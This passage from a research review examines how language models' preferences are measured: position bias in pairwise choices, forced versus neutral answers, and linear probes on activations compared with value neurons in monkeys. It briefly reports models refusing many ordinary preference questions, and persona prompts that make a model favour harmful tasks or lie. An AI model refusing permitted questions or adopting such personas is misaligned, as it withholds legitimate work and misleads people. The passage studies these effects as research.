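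Buchanan and Foster also checked their method on a model with a known preference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0045, then recovered 0.00456 from questions they had not used in training. The training also penalised position effects directly, and the model's reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to 0.987. Training can therefore reduce a strong position effect.

### What pooling both orders hides

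Researchers usually correct for position effects by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers. In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open model picked the same position in both orders, so that its answer depended on position rather than content. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utilities.

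A calculation with the softmax formula shows what pooling does to such answers. Suppose the content of two options gives x an advantage of 1 logit over y, while the first position, labelled A, brings its own advantage. At a temperature of 1, the results are:

| Advantage of first position | x wins when first | x wins when second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
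| 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

The preference for x is the same in all three rows, but the pooled figure falls towards 50% as the position effect grows. With a position advantage of 6 and ten questions in each order, the result would be an exact tie 93% of the time. Pooling prevents the position effect from favouring either option, but it can make a real preference look like indifference.

Anyone with access to the logits can avoid this problem. In the second row, A leads by 3 logits when x comes first and by 1 when y does. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is the true advantage of x. Buchanan and Foster used this correction, which works as long as the position effect is the same in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues pooled counts of answers instead, so their utilities may put some options too close together.

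They defend pooling answers from both orders by arguing that a model that answers "A" even when the options are swapped is indifferent between them. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. For pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Pooling also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out comparisons.

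The car example shows that position matters only when the two options are fairly close. But an option wins in both orders only if its advantage in content exceeds the advantage of position, so repeated "A" answers show only that the difference in value is smaller than the position effect. That means indifference only if the position effect is small. The improvement in fit doesn't show indifference either. A Thurstonian model has no term for position, so removing a position effect should improve its predictions whether the effect reflects indifference or hides a preference.

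In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) examined this problem in nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They posed 18 dilemmas in Korean, 20 times with the options in each order, and called a model position-locked on a dilemma if it mostly gave the same letter in both orders. An indifferent model would appear locked on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18, and Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 when accessed through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool. On one dilemma, Opus answered "B" all 40 times, so pooling the two orders gave each option 50%.

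The researchers then gave Opus the same dilemmas through Anthropic's API, first without reasoning and then with it. The locked share fell from 61% to 39% and then to 22%. They also scored how decisive the pooled choices were, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for the same choice every time. Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 through the API and was 0.64 with reasoning. DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning. So many of the answers that looked balanced did not reflect a lasting indifference. But the models may have formed some of these preferences while reasoning, and Won and colleagues do not treat either set of answers as a model's true values.

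Reasoning accounts for only part of the change in Opus, since it was off in both the command-line tool and the first test through the programming interface. The command-line tool adds its own hidden instructions, which may have contributed. When the researchers added generic instructions for an AI agent, Opus's choice probabilities changed by 0.17 on average. Opus also stopped refusing to answer, whereas it had refused 85 of 720 questions without the instructions. A probe's target utilities could therefore depend on instructions that the experimenter never sees.

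Letting a model reason before it chooses does not reliably reduce position effects. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their thinking before choosing, the position effect grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. Part of the increase arose because the models became more decisive in general, but the position effect also grew relative to the effect of a higher return. These results don't contradict the finding that reasoning can help, because the studies used different models and tasks.

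*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies the pairwise method to newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, ranking countries, companies, public figures and Pokémon. The models give a brief reason with each choice, and the team runs every pair in both orders to cancel position effects. Won and colleagues' results suggest also reporting how often each model gives the same letter in both orders, so that readers can tell apparent ties from real ones.

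### Letting a model decline to choose

A forced choice can also make a preference appear stronger than it is. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, then compared the curves to find numbers of lives with equal utility. According to these utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

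In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries using rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. The researchers conclude that a model constructs its answers in response to the question's format rather than reporting a stable preference.

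The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-4o may have learned in training to answer that all lives are equal and still favour some countries when a task has no neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues similarly say that the model may deny having such preferences if asked outright. Neither experiment required a decision with consequences, such as dividing a medical budget, so neither can show which answer better predicts what GPT-4o would do. A probe trained on forced choices may therefore reproduce a ranking that the model contradicts whenever it can answer neutrally.

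Khan and colleagues also varied the format of survey questions, which they gave to five models. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the average answers of people in different countries typically differ. In another test, models compared cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, and some of their preferences changed considerably when the models were asked to explain their reasoning first.

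Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. They based one ranking on the model's answers when asked which of two values it puts first, and the other on its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to choose every time, the two rankings often agreed poorly. For Llama 3.1 405B, their rank correlation was about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions comparing two values, and the researchers discarded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

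Many of the forced answers to the abstract questions were evidently close to noise, and removing them left preferences that better matched the decisions. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models declined to choose so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. An experimenter therefore has to choose between a full ranking that includes weak preferences and a more trustworthy ranking with gaps.

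### Do models choose according to their stated values?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorse with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. One of the 23 base questions asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one or two others. If a model endorses the principle in 90% of paraphrased questions but follows it in 53% of scenarios, its deviation is 0.37. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

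These figures probably overstate how often the models contradict themselves. Someone can, without contradiction, approve of sacrificing one person for five and refuse to sacrifice two. Some base questions also concern other people. One asks whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, but the scenarios tell the model that it is Peter or Kate and ask which of two people it likes. The model could answer both questions sincerely and still receive a high deviation score.

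Other results show more agreement between a ranking and later choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much more often than chance would produce with a long list of options, but the remaining answers show that the fitted ranking predicts choices imperfectly once the format changes.

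In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) ranked models' values with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as softmax with two options. They compared the predictions with behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations. On a small set of value pairs, the predictions matched behaviour well for most models. But rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally did not change whether the model refused. The researchers describe the work as an interim note, and the agreement needs testing on more values.

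Concrete decisions may give a steadier ranking than self-reports. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions moderately changed how models described their own values but hardly changed their choices between actions that express different values. Translation had little effect even on the questionnaire scores, which correlated at 0.954 or higher between the English and Chinese versions for each of ten models.

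Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave frontier models 50 clinical dilemmas and found that they made highly consistent decisions when asked repeatedly, even in cases that sharply divided physicians. But repeating a question measures only the noise in the answers. A model that always chose the first option would look just as consistent unless the order of the options changed.

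Deliberate persuasion can also change a model's priorities. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' value rankings are not stable, and found that scenarios were the most effective form of persuasion. A ranking measured with one set of prompts is therefore a reasonable target for a probe used with similar prompts, but researchers need to measure it again before relying on it in a very different context.

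## How well can a linear probe recover the ranking?

Linear probes recover much of a language model's ranking of options, even for kinds of task they were not fitted on. A separate program that only analyses the text of each option's description can also predict part of the ranking, so some of the probes' accuracy comes from the descriptions rather than from how the model values the options.

### Probes in models of different sizes

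Mazeika and colleagues tried probes on models of many sizes. They gave each model one outcome at a time, such as receiving a kayak, and recorded the model's activations. When they had fitted utilities directly, each outcome had its own adjustable mean and variance. A probe instead calculates the mean and variance from the outcome's activation, so only the probe's weights are adjustable. They fitted these weights to the same forced choices and measured how often the resulting utilities predicted choices left out of the fit.

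The predictions were more accurate in later layers and in larger models. In the largest models, they were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. The paper infers that the models contain internal representations of utility.

The team compared models using the layer with the highest test accuracy in each. This favours larger models, which have more layers, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126. If random error in each layer's accuracy had a standard deviation of one percentage point, picking the best layer would add about 1.8 points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one. That difference of about 0.8 points would be smaller if neighbouring layers made similar errors. Larger models also did better in the layer-by-layer results, so the number of layers probably explains little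 of the trend.

The width of the activations is a more serious problem. Even the smallest model on the paper's list, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has 896 coordinates per activation, and there are only 500 outcomes, so a linear probe can give the outcomes almost any set of utilities. If the outcomes in the held-out comparisons also appeared in the training comparisons, a probe could do well by learning a separate utility for each one. Wider activations make this easier, which again favours larger models. But all of a model's layers have the same width, so width can't explain why accuracy rises with depth.

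Larger models also choose more consistently, which makes their choices easier to predict by any method. The gap between the probe and the directly fitted utilities is therefore more informative than the probe's accuracy alone, and it narrowed as models grew. Testing a probe on options that never appear in its training data would provide stronger evidence.

### From choices between tasks to a probe

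Gilg and colleagues ran such a test on two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. Their 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition math problems, harmful requests, and prompts that put a model's values in conflict.

The researchers first measured each model's ranking of tasks. They gave the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one, name it and complete it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, reports that each task was compared about 15 times, mostly with tasks of similar estimated utility. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. Gemma's favourite tasks included writing a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*. Its least favourite included requests to help bribe employees to leak information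 and to help fake videos of satisfied customers.

Next, they ran the model on each task alone and recorded one activation at the end of the prompt. They used the end-of-turn token for Gemma and the last token before the reply for Qwen. In Gemma, three different positions after the task text gave correlations within 0.01 of one another. Averaging the activations over the task's own tokens worked less well.

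The last step was to fit a ridge probe to 4,000 of the tasks. Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates, more than the number of training tasks, so the probe needed a penalty on large weights, but the exact size of the penalty, α, made little difference. On validation tasks, r was 0.865 with α at 1,000, 0.870 at 4,642 and 0.862 at 21,544.

The probe learns from one option at a time, just as Rich and Wallis trained their decoder on single pictures. It therefore can't be detecting a decision between two tasks.

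The probe might still be detecting whether the model is about to refuse. At the end of a harmful request, the model's activation probably contains information about whether it will comply or decline. Harmful requests are near the bottom of Gemma's ranking, so a probe that detected an approaching refusal would get a large part of the ranking right, even if it had no information about whether the model prefers, say, poetry to programming.

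### What the scores mean

The researchers tested each probe on new tasks from familiar topics and on unseen topics, leaving out each of the 14 topics in turn.

| Model | r on new tasks | r on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A correlation of 0.867 means that the probe accounts for 75% of the variation in the utilities of new tasks. For Qwen, the share is 89%. On unseen topics, the shares fall to 70% and 76%, respectively.

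Most of the gap between Gemma's correlation of 0.867 and a perfect 1 comes from error in the probe, and only a little from noise in the measured utilities. In the earlier write-up, repeating the whole set of comparisons gave utilities that correlated with the originals at 0.94. By a standard formula, a probe that recovered Gemma's underlying utilities perfectly would correlate with one set of measurements at √0.94, or about 0.97.

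The scores for unseen topics are impressive, but they don't show how well the probe ranks tasks within a new topic. The researchers pooled the predictions for all 14 topics before calculating r, so differences between topics count towards it. If these differences made up 70% of the variance in utilities, a probe that gave every task its topic's average utility would score √0.7, or about 0.84, without distinguishing between any two tasks on the same topic.

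A probe trained on no examples of a topic can't memorise that topic's average, but it may infer it from similar topics. Harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate a model are separate topics in this dataset, and a probe trained on two of them could probably predict that the third ranks low. Averaging the correlations within each topic would be a harder test.

Pairwise accuracy shows better than correlation how often the probe confuses tasks with similar utilities. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe with an r of 0.86 on Gemma predicted 77% of the model's choices. The highest achievable score was about 87%, because even the fitted utilities did not predict every choice. Guessing gives 50%, so the probe achieved 27 of the roughly 37 percentage points available above chance.

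The same write-up applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and obtained an r of 0.915, but the probe did poorly on safety-related topics. GPT-OSS refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests and 34% on security and legal tasks, and a refusal doesn't show which of two tasks the model prefers. The probe predicted these topics better when it was trained without them, which suggests that refusals had distorted the utilities. A low score on such topics may therefore reflect problems with the measured ranking more than what the activations encode.

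### Does the probe detect value or only a description?

Neuroscientists had to show that OFC neurons track a monkey's preferences and not just the amount of liquid on offer. Probes raise a similar problem because they could partly predict the ranking just by detecting each task's topic.

One way to estimate how much a description alone can explain is to use a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its meaning. The researcher fits a ridge probe to these vectors, using the same utilities as targets. The encoder has no access to Gemma's activations, so the resulting probe can use only what the text says. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* compared three sources of vectors for predicting Gemma's choices on unseen topics:

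| Source of the vectors | r on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, the chat model that made the choices | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B base model | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

The base model is Gemma before it was trained to be an assistant, when it had learned only to continue text. Its activations predicted the assistant's choices fairly well, even though it made none of them. The write-up gives two possible explanations. The base model may already represent what a character in a text would value, or it may have rich descriptive features that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences.

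The small encoder was a weak baseline. A reader pointed out that it had only 22 million parameters, compared with Gemma's 27 billion, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion. The baseline using this larger encoder scored close to the base model. Much of the information that had seemed specific to Gemma was therefore available to any program that represents the text well enough.

Gilg and colleagues use the larger encoder. Probes on the models' own activations still had higher correlation and pairwise accuracy than probes on the encoder's vectors, for both Gemma and Qwen, and the advantage was larger on unseen topics. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the ranking that the encoder's vectors lack, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

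That extra information may be a better summary of the task rather than the model's own valuation of it. Training as an assistant may teach a model to gather information about a request at the end of the user's message, which is where the probe's activations come from. The chat model could then summarize the task better than the base model without representing how much it likes the task. The two Gemma scores also aren't perfectly comparable, because the base model's activations came from the last token of the prompt, while the chat model's came from a marker between turns.

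The same reader proposed a better comparison using two chat models with different preferences. If each model has special access to its own preferences, a probe on its activations should predict its choices better than a probe on the other model's activations does. If one model merely summarised text better, its probe would better predict both models' choices.

Gilg and colleagues also compared the encoder baseline with their preference vector on about 500 harmful prompts and 500 benign rewrites of them. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated the two groups better. So a probe's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is no evidence that it detects what the model values.

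The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although the researchers fitted it only to choices between tasks. On everyday factual claims that Gemma reliably judged correctly, the average scores of true and false claims differed by 1.9 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true claim would score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time. The vector might represent a broad sense of good and bad, with true statements on the good side. But the encoder baseline was competitive here too, so the separation could come from text features that true claims share with preferred tasks.

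The researchers acknowledge that their baseline may be partly evaluative, since they fitted it to utilities. A more basic problem is that, as long as a model's preferences stay the same, its ranking depends only on the tasks' text, so a good enough description could in principle predict all of it. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a probe reads the model's values or only a description of the tasks. Changing the model's preferences while keeping the wording fixed could help distinguish the two, as satiety did by changing the monkeys' preferences for the same juices.

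### How the signal changes through the layers

Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at 20 of Gemma's 62 layers and found no point at which the ranking suddenly became readable. If a model first works out what a task is and then evaluates it, the ranking might become readable only after many layers. But the correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, and then slowly declined. At the end-of-turn token it peaked at 0.825, slightly lower than in the main test.

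By layer 2, the model has done very little processing, so the information there probably consists of simple features such as characteristic words. The correlation of 0.6 at that layer corresponds to 36% of the variation in utilities, more than half of the 68% that the best probe explains with a correlation of 0.825. The layer 2 result fits the results from text encoders, and it is a more demanding baseline than chance for any claim about valuation.

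The early signal differs from the later one, however. The team compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. From about layer 29 onwards, the similarity between probes from any two layers was at least 0.5, and between those from neighbouring layers at least 0.8. Probes from early layers were nearly perpendicular to these later probes. Probes from later layers also predicted well on other later layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

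So the ranking has a stable linear form in the second half of the model and a different form before that. The form could change because the model moves from describing the task to evaluating it. It could equally change because the model re-encodes the same description. Something similar happened in Kimmel and colleagues' monkeys, where one combination of neurons carried information about an offer's size and a different combination carried it later.

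### Removing the direction and fitting again

A single successful probe doesn't show how many directions in the activations can predict the ranking. To find out, Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe at Gemma's layer 32, removed its direction from all the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. If ŵ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, removing it from an activation x gives

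x′ = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ

For example, let ŵ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 10). Then x·ŵ is 3 + 8 = 11, and x′ is (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Applying the old weights to x′ gives 0, as it would for any other task, so they can no longer be used to distinguish tasks and the next probe has to find a different direction.

On familiar topics, each new probe predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well as the one before, even after the researchers removed the earlier probe's direction. On unseen topics, the first probe worked, but the correlation fell sharply once they removed its direction. They calculated r within each unseen topic and averaged the results, so the first probe's success did not depend on differences between topics.

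The researchers conclude that the later directions encode features tied to particular topics. Such features can give high scores. For example, suppose a model ranks mathematics above fiction and fiction above harmful requests. Many combinations of coordinates can distinguish the three topics and assign them utilities in the right order, so removing one combination leaves plenty of others. But none of them can be used to rank a recipe, because they don't measure anything that recipes share with the other three topics.

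This result shows that correlation on new tasks from familiar topics is a weak test of a probe. Several of these probes would have looked successful by that measure but failed on a new topic. The first direction contains something more general, which might be the model's valuation or another property that matters across topics, such as whether a request is safe to fulfil. The researchers claim that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one that tracks preferences.

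### A ranking of demographic groups

A smaller study, *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026), found a similar direction for a more sensitive kind of ranking. It fitted Thurstonian utilities to the pairwise choices of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranking 15 demographic groups, defined by race, gender or both, across eight policy areas. All three models ranked marginalised groups highest and dominant groups lowest, the reverse of their relative advantages in society.

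A linear direction in the models' activations predicted the full ranking from neutral sentences alone, so the ranking, as with Gilg and colleagues' tasks, was readable when the model was not making a choice. But the direction overlapped substantially with the one that encodes gender, though not with the one for race, so it may predict the ranking partly by detecting which gender a sentence mentions. The overlap was incomplete, since the direction did not account for all of the separation between genders. With only 15 groups and thousands of coordinates, many directions could fit the ranking, so a good fit can't show whether the models represent the groups' utilities as such.

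Sainath found that adding the separate gaps for race and gender overestimated the largest gap between combined groups by 26% to 40%. For example, if the gender gap were 1.1 and the race gap 1.5, their sum would be 2.6, but the actual gap between the most and least favoured combinations might be only 2.0. Because a linear probe adds the contributions of its inputs, it would predict 2.6 if the model represented a combined group as the sum of a race vector and a gender vector. It can predict the smaller gap only if the model's activations for the combination differ from that sum.

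The base models already had the hierarchy, and training as an assistant made it several times stronger. Sainath suggests that it comes from the text used for initial training. Gemma's base model also predicted the chat model's choices to some extent. Both studies therefore indicate that part of what a preference probe detects exists before a model learns to act as an assistant.

### Expected success is different from preference

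Xu and colleagues use the term "value neurons" for coordinates that help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Unlike the probes above, theirs is a small two-layer neural network, so it can capture relations that a weighted sum would miss. It also has a different target, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They trained the probe by temporal-difference learning. After every token of an answer, the probe estimates the chance of eventual success. Training moves each estimate closer to the one after the next token, and the last estimate closer to the actual reward. For example, if the estimate is 0.6 before a crucial step in a proof and 0.9 after it, training raises the earlier estimate.

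To find the most important coordinates, the team discarded those with the smallest weights in the probe's first layer. The rest predicted success about as well as the full set, even when they made up less than 1% of it. The team scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a question the model answers correctly gets a higher estimate than one it answers wrongly. This is the same calculation as choice probability, with correct and wrong answers in place of the monkey's two choices, and 0.5 is again chance.

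Before the model had written any of its answer, value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. That score uses whichever pruning level worked best, so it may be inflated. A linear probe on the full activation scored 0.60, and question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both sets. By the end of the answer, the AUC for value neurons was mostly above 0.8, so the model's activations contain much more information about success once it has worked through the problem.

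Setting the selected coordinates to zero badly damaged reasoning. When the top 1% of value neurons in layer 5 were set to zero, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 1.2%. Setting a random 1% to zero left accuracy at 74.4%. In a separate test at layer 2, the model lost 38 percentage points on mathematics but only 3 on one test of factual recall, and gained almost 4 on another.

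These results show that the coordinates matter for reasoning, but not that they matter because they represent expected success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large values. Setting coordinates with such large values to zero could disrupt the model's calculations regardless of what the coordinates represent.

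A model's expected success at a task can differ from its preference for that task. It may rank writing a misleading advertisement last although it could easily write one, or choose a difficult mathematics problem over an easy summary. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the questions come one at a time and every correct answer earns the same reward, so their "value" doesn't measure whether the model would choose one question over another. In a monkey's gamble, this value would correspond to the probability of getting a drink when the drink is always the same.

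The probability of success can still contribute to preference, as it does when a monkey chooses between gambles. If a model tends to choose tasks it can do well, value neurons and a preference probe will partly agree. Researchers could measure the overlap by recording a model's choices and its success rate on the same tasks. They could then test whether the probe still predicts choices between tasks the model is equally likely to complete correctly.

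## Does the recovered ranking hold when the context changes?

A ranking recovered in one context carries over only partly to another. In monkeys, OFC neurons switch to encoding new juices when the juices on offer change, but they keep their roles in the decision. In language models, a probe trained on the default Assistant detects many of the preference changes that a prompt produces, but poorly predicts the choices of a very different character.

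A decoder's output can change in a new context because the agent wants different things or because its activity represents the same wants differently. Suppose a monkey drinks grape juice until it prefers apple. If its neurons still track the same juices, a decoder with the old weights will give grape juice a lower value and correctly rank apple first. Now suppose the monkey's tastes stay the same, but the neurons that tracked grape juice start to track apple juice. The decoder will then give the value of apple juice as the value of grape juice. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the monkey's choices again in the new context.

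### Neurons that switch to a new juice

In *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* (Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, 2016), monkeys chose between juices A and B in the first half of a session and between C and D in the second. If each neuron responded to the taste of one particular juice, different neurons would have had to track C and D than had tracked A and B.

Most cells kept their role but switched to one of the new juices. One cell tracked the value of the kiwi punch on offer in the first block and of the apple juice in the second. A chosen juice cell at first fired more when the monkey took lemon Kool-Aid, and later when the monkey took grape juice.

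The team recorded 718 neurons in these sessions and 387 in control sessions where the juices stayed the same. Sorting cells into groups involves some error, so a few cells seemed to change roles even in the control sessions. These apparent changes were not significantly more common when the juices changed (p = 0.11). The test could have missed a small increase, but it would probably have detected a change in most cells' roles.

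Most cells that tracked the preferred juice in the first block also tracked the preferred juice in the second, and the same was true for the less preferred juice. In a follow-up with 329 cells, the monkeys first chose between A and B, preferring A, and then between A and a juice C that they liked even more. Cells that had tracked A typically switched to C, while cells that had tracked B switched to A. The cells seemed to follow a juice's rank rather than its taste. But they may instead have followed the range of amounts on offer, because the preferred juice always came in a narrower range.

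These results seem to conflict with Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding that a cell's response to one juice did not depend on the alternative. But their experiment mixed all three pairings of three juices within a session, so the set of juices stayed the same throughout. Cells may switch only when that set changes.

A decoder fitted in the first block of the follow-up would assign values to the wrong juices in the second. Its weights for the value of A would return the value of C, and its weights for B would return the value of A. The outputs would still track the values of the better and the worse juice, but the experimenter would have to work out which juice each one referred to.

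### Stability over months and seconds

If the menu stays the same, the code in the OFC can last for much of an animal's life. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) used two-photon calcium imaging, which detects fluorescence from active cells, to follow individual neurons for up to 40 weeks in mice performing a juice-choice task. The researchers compared each cell's activity pattern between sessions and checked whether it still encoded the same variable. The patterns drifted slightly, but they estimated that the drift was too slow to reorganize the circuit within the animal's lifetime.

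The code is less stable within a single trial. Enel, Wallis and Rich (2020), in *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys pictures that each signalled one of four values. After a delay, the monkey moved a joystick in a direction unrelated to the picture and then received its reward, either juice or an increase in an on-screen bar that it could later exchange for juice. Of the 798 single neurons and small clusters recorded in the OFC, 73% encoded value at some point before the reward, but only 7% did so for more than half of the delay.

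The team tested how long one set of weights would work by training a decoder on activity from one moment and applying it to every other moment. A decoder trained and tested 250 ms after the picture appeared identified the value with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Decoders worked fairly well across different moments in the period from about half a second after the picture appeared until the joystick instruction. Outside that period, they mostly worked only near the moment they were trained on.

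Enel and colleagues then searched the same recordings for a more stable code. They selected the units that helped a decoder work across the whole delay and combined their activity to reduce changes over time. With about 107 of the 798 units, one set of weights could decode value throughout the delay. A different selection of units gave a code that changed from moment to moment, and the two selections overlapped no more than expected by chance.

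A brain area that requires the value at an unpredictable moment could use the stable code. The changing code also carries information about time and could help the animal prepare for the next event. The analysis shows that both codes are available, but not which one the rest of the brain uses. A decoder that stops working after a second is therefore weak evidence that the value is no longer encoded.

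A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it has no equivalent of slow drift over weeks. But a single sentence in a prompt can change its preferences, and researchers can test whether a probe's output changes accordingly.

### Changing one preference with a prompt

Gilg and colleagues began by placing an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before tasks about cheese. They compared the change in the model's choices with the change in the probe's score. The probe had learned only from choices made without such instructions. The two changes correlated at about 0.95.

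That is strong evidence that the probe detects more than a task's topic, since the task was the same under both instructions. But the instructions push some tasks sharply up and others sharply down, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The probe might also respond to a simple match between a word in the task and a nearby expression of liking.

Two harder versions of the test put the subject and the type of task in conflict. In one, the model might be told that it hates cheese and then be given a math problem about cheese. In the other, the instruction itself gave opposing preferences, for example that the model loves cheese but finds math tedious, which leaves unclear how much a math problem about cheese should appeal to it. The probe's score still correlated with the model's choices, at 0.86 in the first version and 0.88 in the second. It also predicted the utilities measured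 under these instructions better than the model's original utilities did.

The finest-grained test changed only the last sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". The team then ranked 50 tasks by how much the edit changed the probe's score for each. The task that matched the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen. Guessing would put it first about once in 50 tries. Both of Qwen's misses involved the same competition math problem.

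Across all 50 tasks, however, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the models' choices at only 0.62 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen. The probe was therefore very good at identifying the task that an edit targeted, but less good at measuring the edit's effect on the other tasks. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

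### A character that prefers harmful tasks

A prompt can also replace the model's whole character. One persona in the study, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers used the probe to score the same harmful requests and benign rewrites, first for the default Assistant and then for Kross. If the probe measures what the current persona wants, switching to Kross should move the harmful requests' scores above those of the benign rewrites.

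The difference in probe score between harmful and benign requests clearly changed sign in only one setting. The researchers supplied a reply as if Gemma had written it and took the activation at the marker that ends the reply. There, the difference went from −4.52 for the Assistant to +1.15 for Kross. At the end of the user's message, where the Gemma probe's training data came from, it shrank towards zero but kept its sign. In Qwen, it shrank without changing sign at both positions.

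A text encoder given the same persona prompts did not reproduce Gemma's reversal, so a description of the text probably can't explain the reversal. The weaker results elsewhere are harder to interpret, because the probe may have only partly tracked the change in preferences, or the model may not have fully adopted the character. When the researchers asked Gemma, as Kross, what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the role and recommended empathy and personal growth.

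Results for other preferences also varied by model. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements went from 1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations, and this time the sign changed at both positions. The effect in Qwen was smaller. With political statements, prompts that made the model a Democrat or a Republican cleanly reversed Qwen's scores, but in Gemma the Democrat prompt had a large effect and the Republican prompt almost none.

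### Transfer between personas

To find out whether different personas encode preferences in the same way, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's full ranking of tasks under six persona prompts: Kross, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They chose these six from a larger set because their rankings differed. The mathematician liked physics and number theory and disliked writing romantic comedy, while the slacker liked answering the question of whether sharks are mammals.

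They then applied the Assistant's probe to activations recorded under each of the other personas. A probe that simply repeated the Assistant's ranking would do well for any persona with similar tastes, so the researchers used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as a baseline. For Kross and the Assistant, that correlation was −0.146, but the Assistant's probe predicted Kross's utilities with a correlation of 0.243. Its scores must have changed with the persona, shifting toward Kross's utilities. The probe did better than the baseline for all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona.

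The correlation of 0.243 beats the baseline but accounts for only 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. The average correlation over all 42 combinations was about 0.44, which accounts for 19% of the variation, compared with 75% for the Assistant's probe on the Assistant's own new tasks.

The probes were also biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 combinations of training and test personas that excluded the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the utilities of its training persona, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. A probe trained on the mathematician would thus tend to rank a long proof too high for the slacker.

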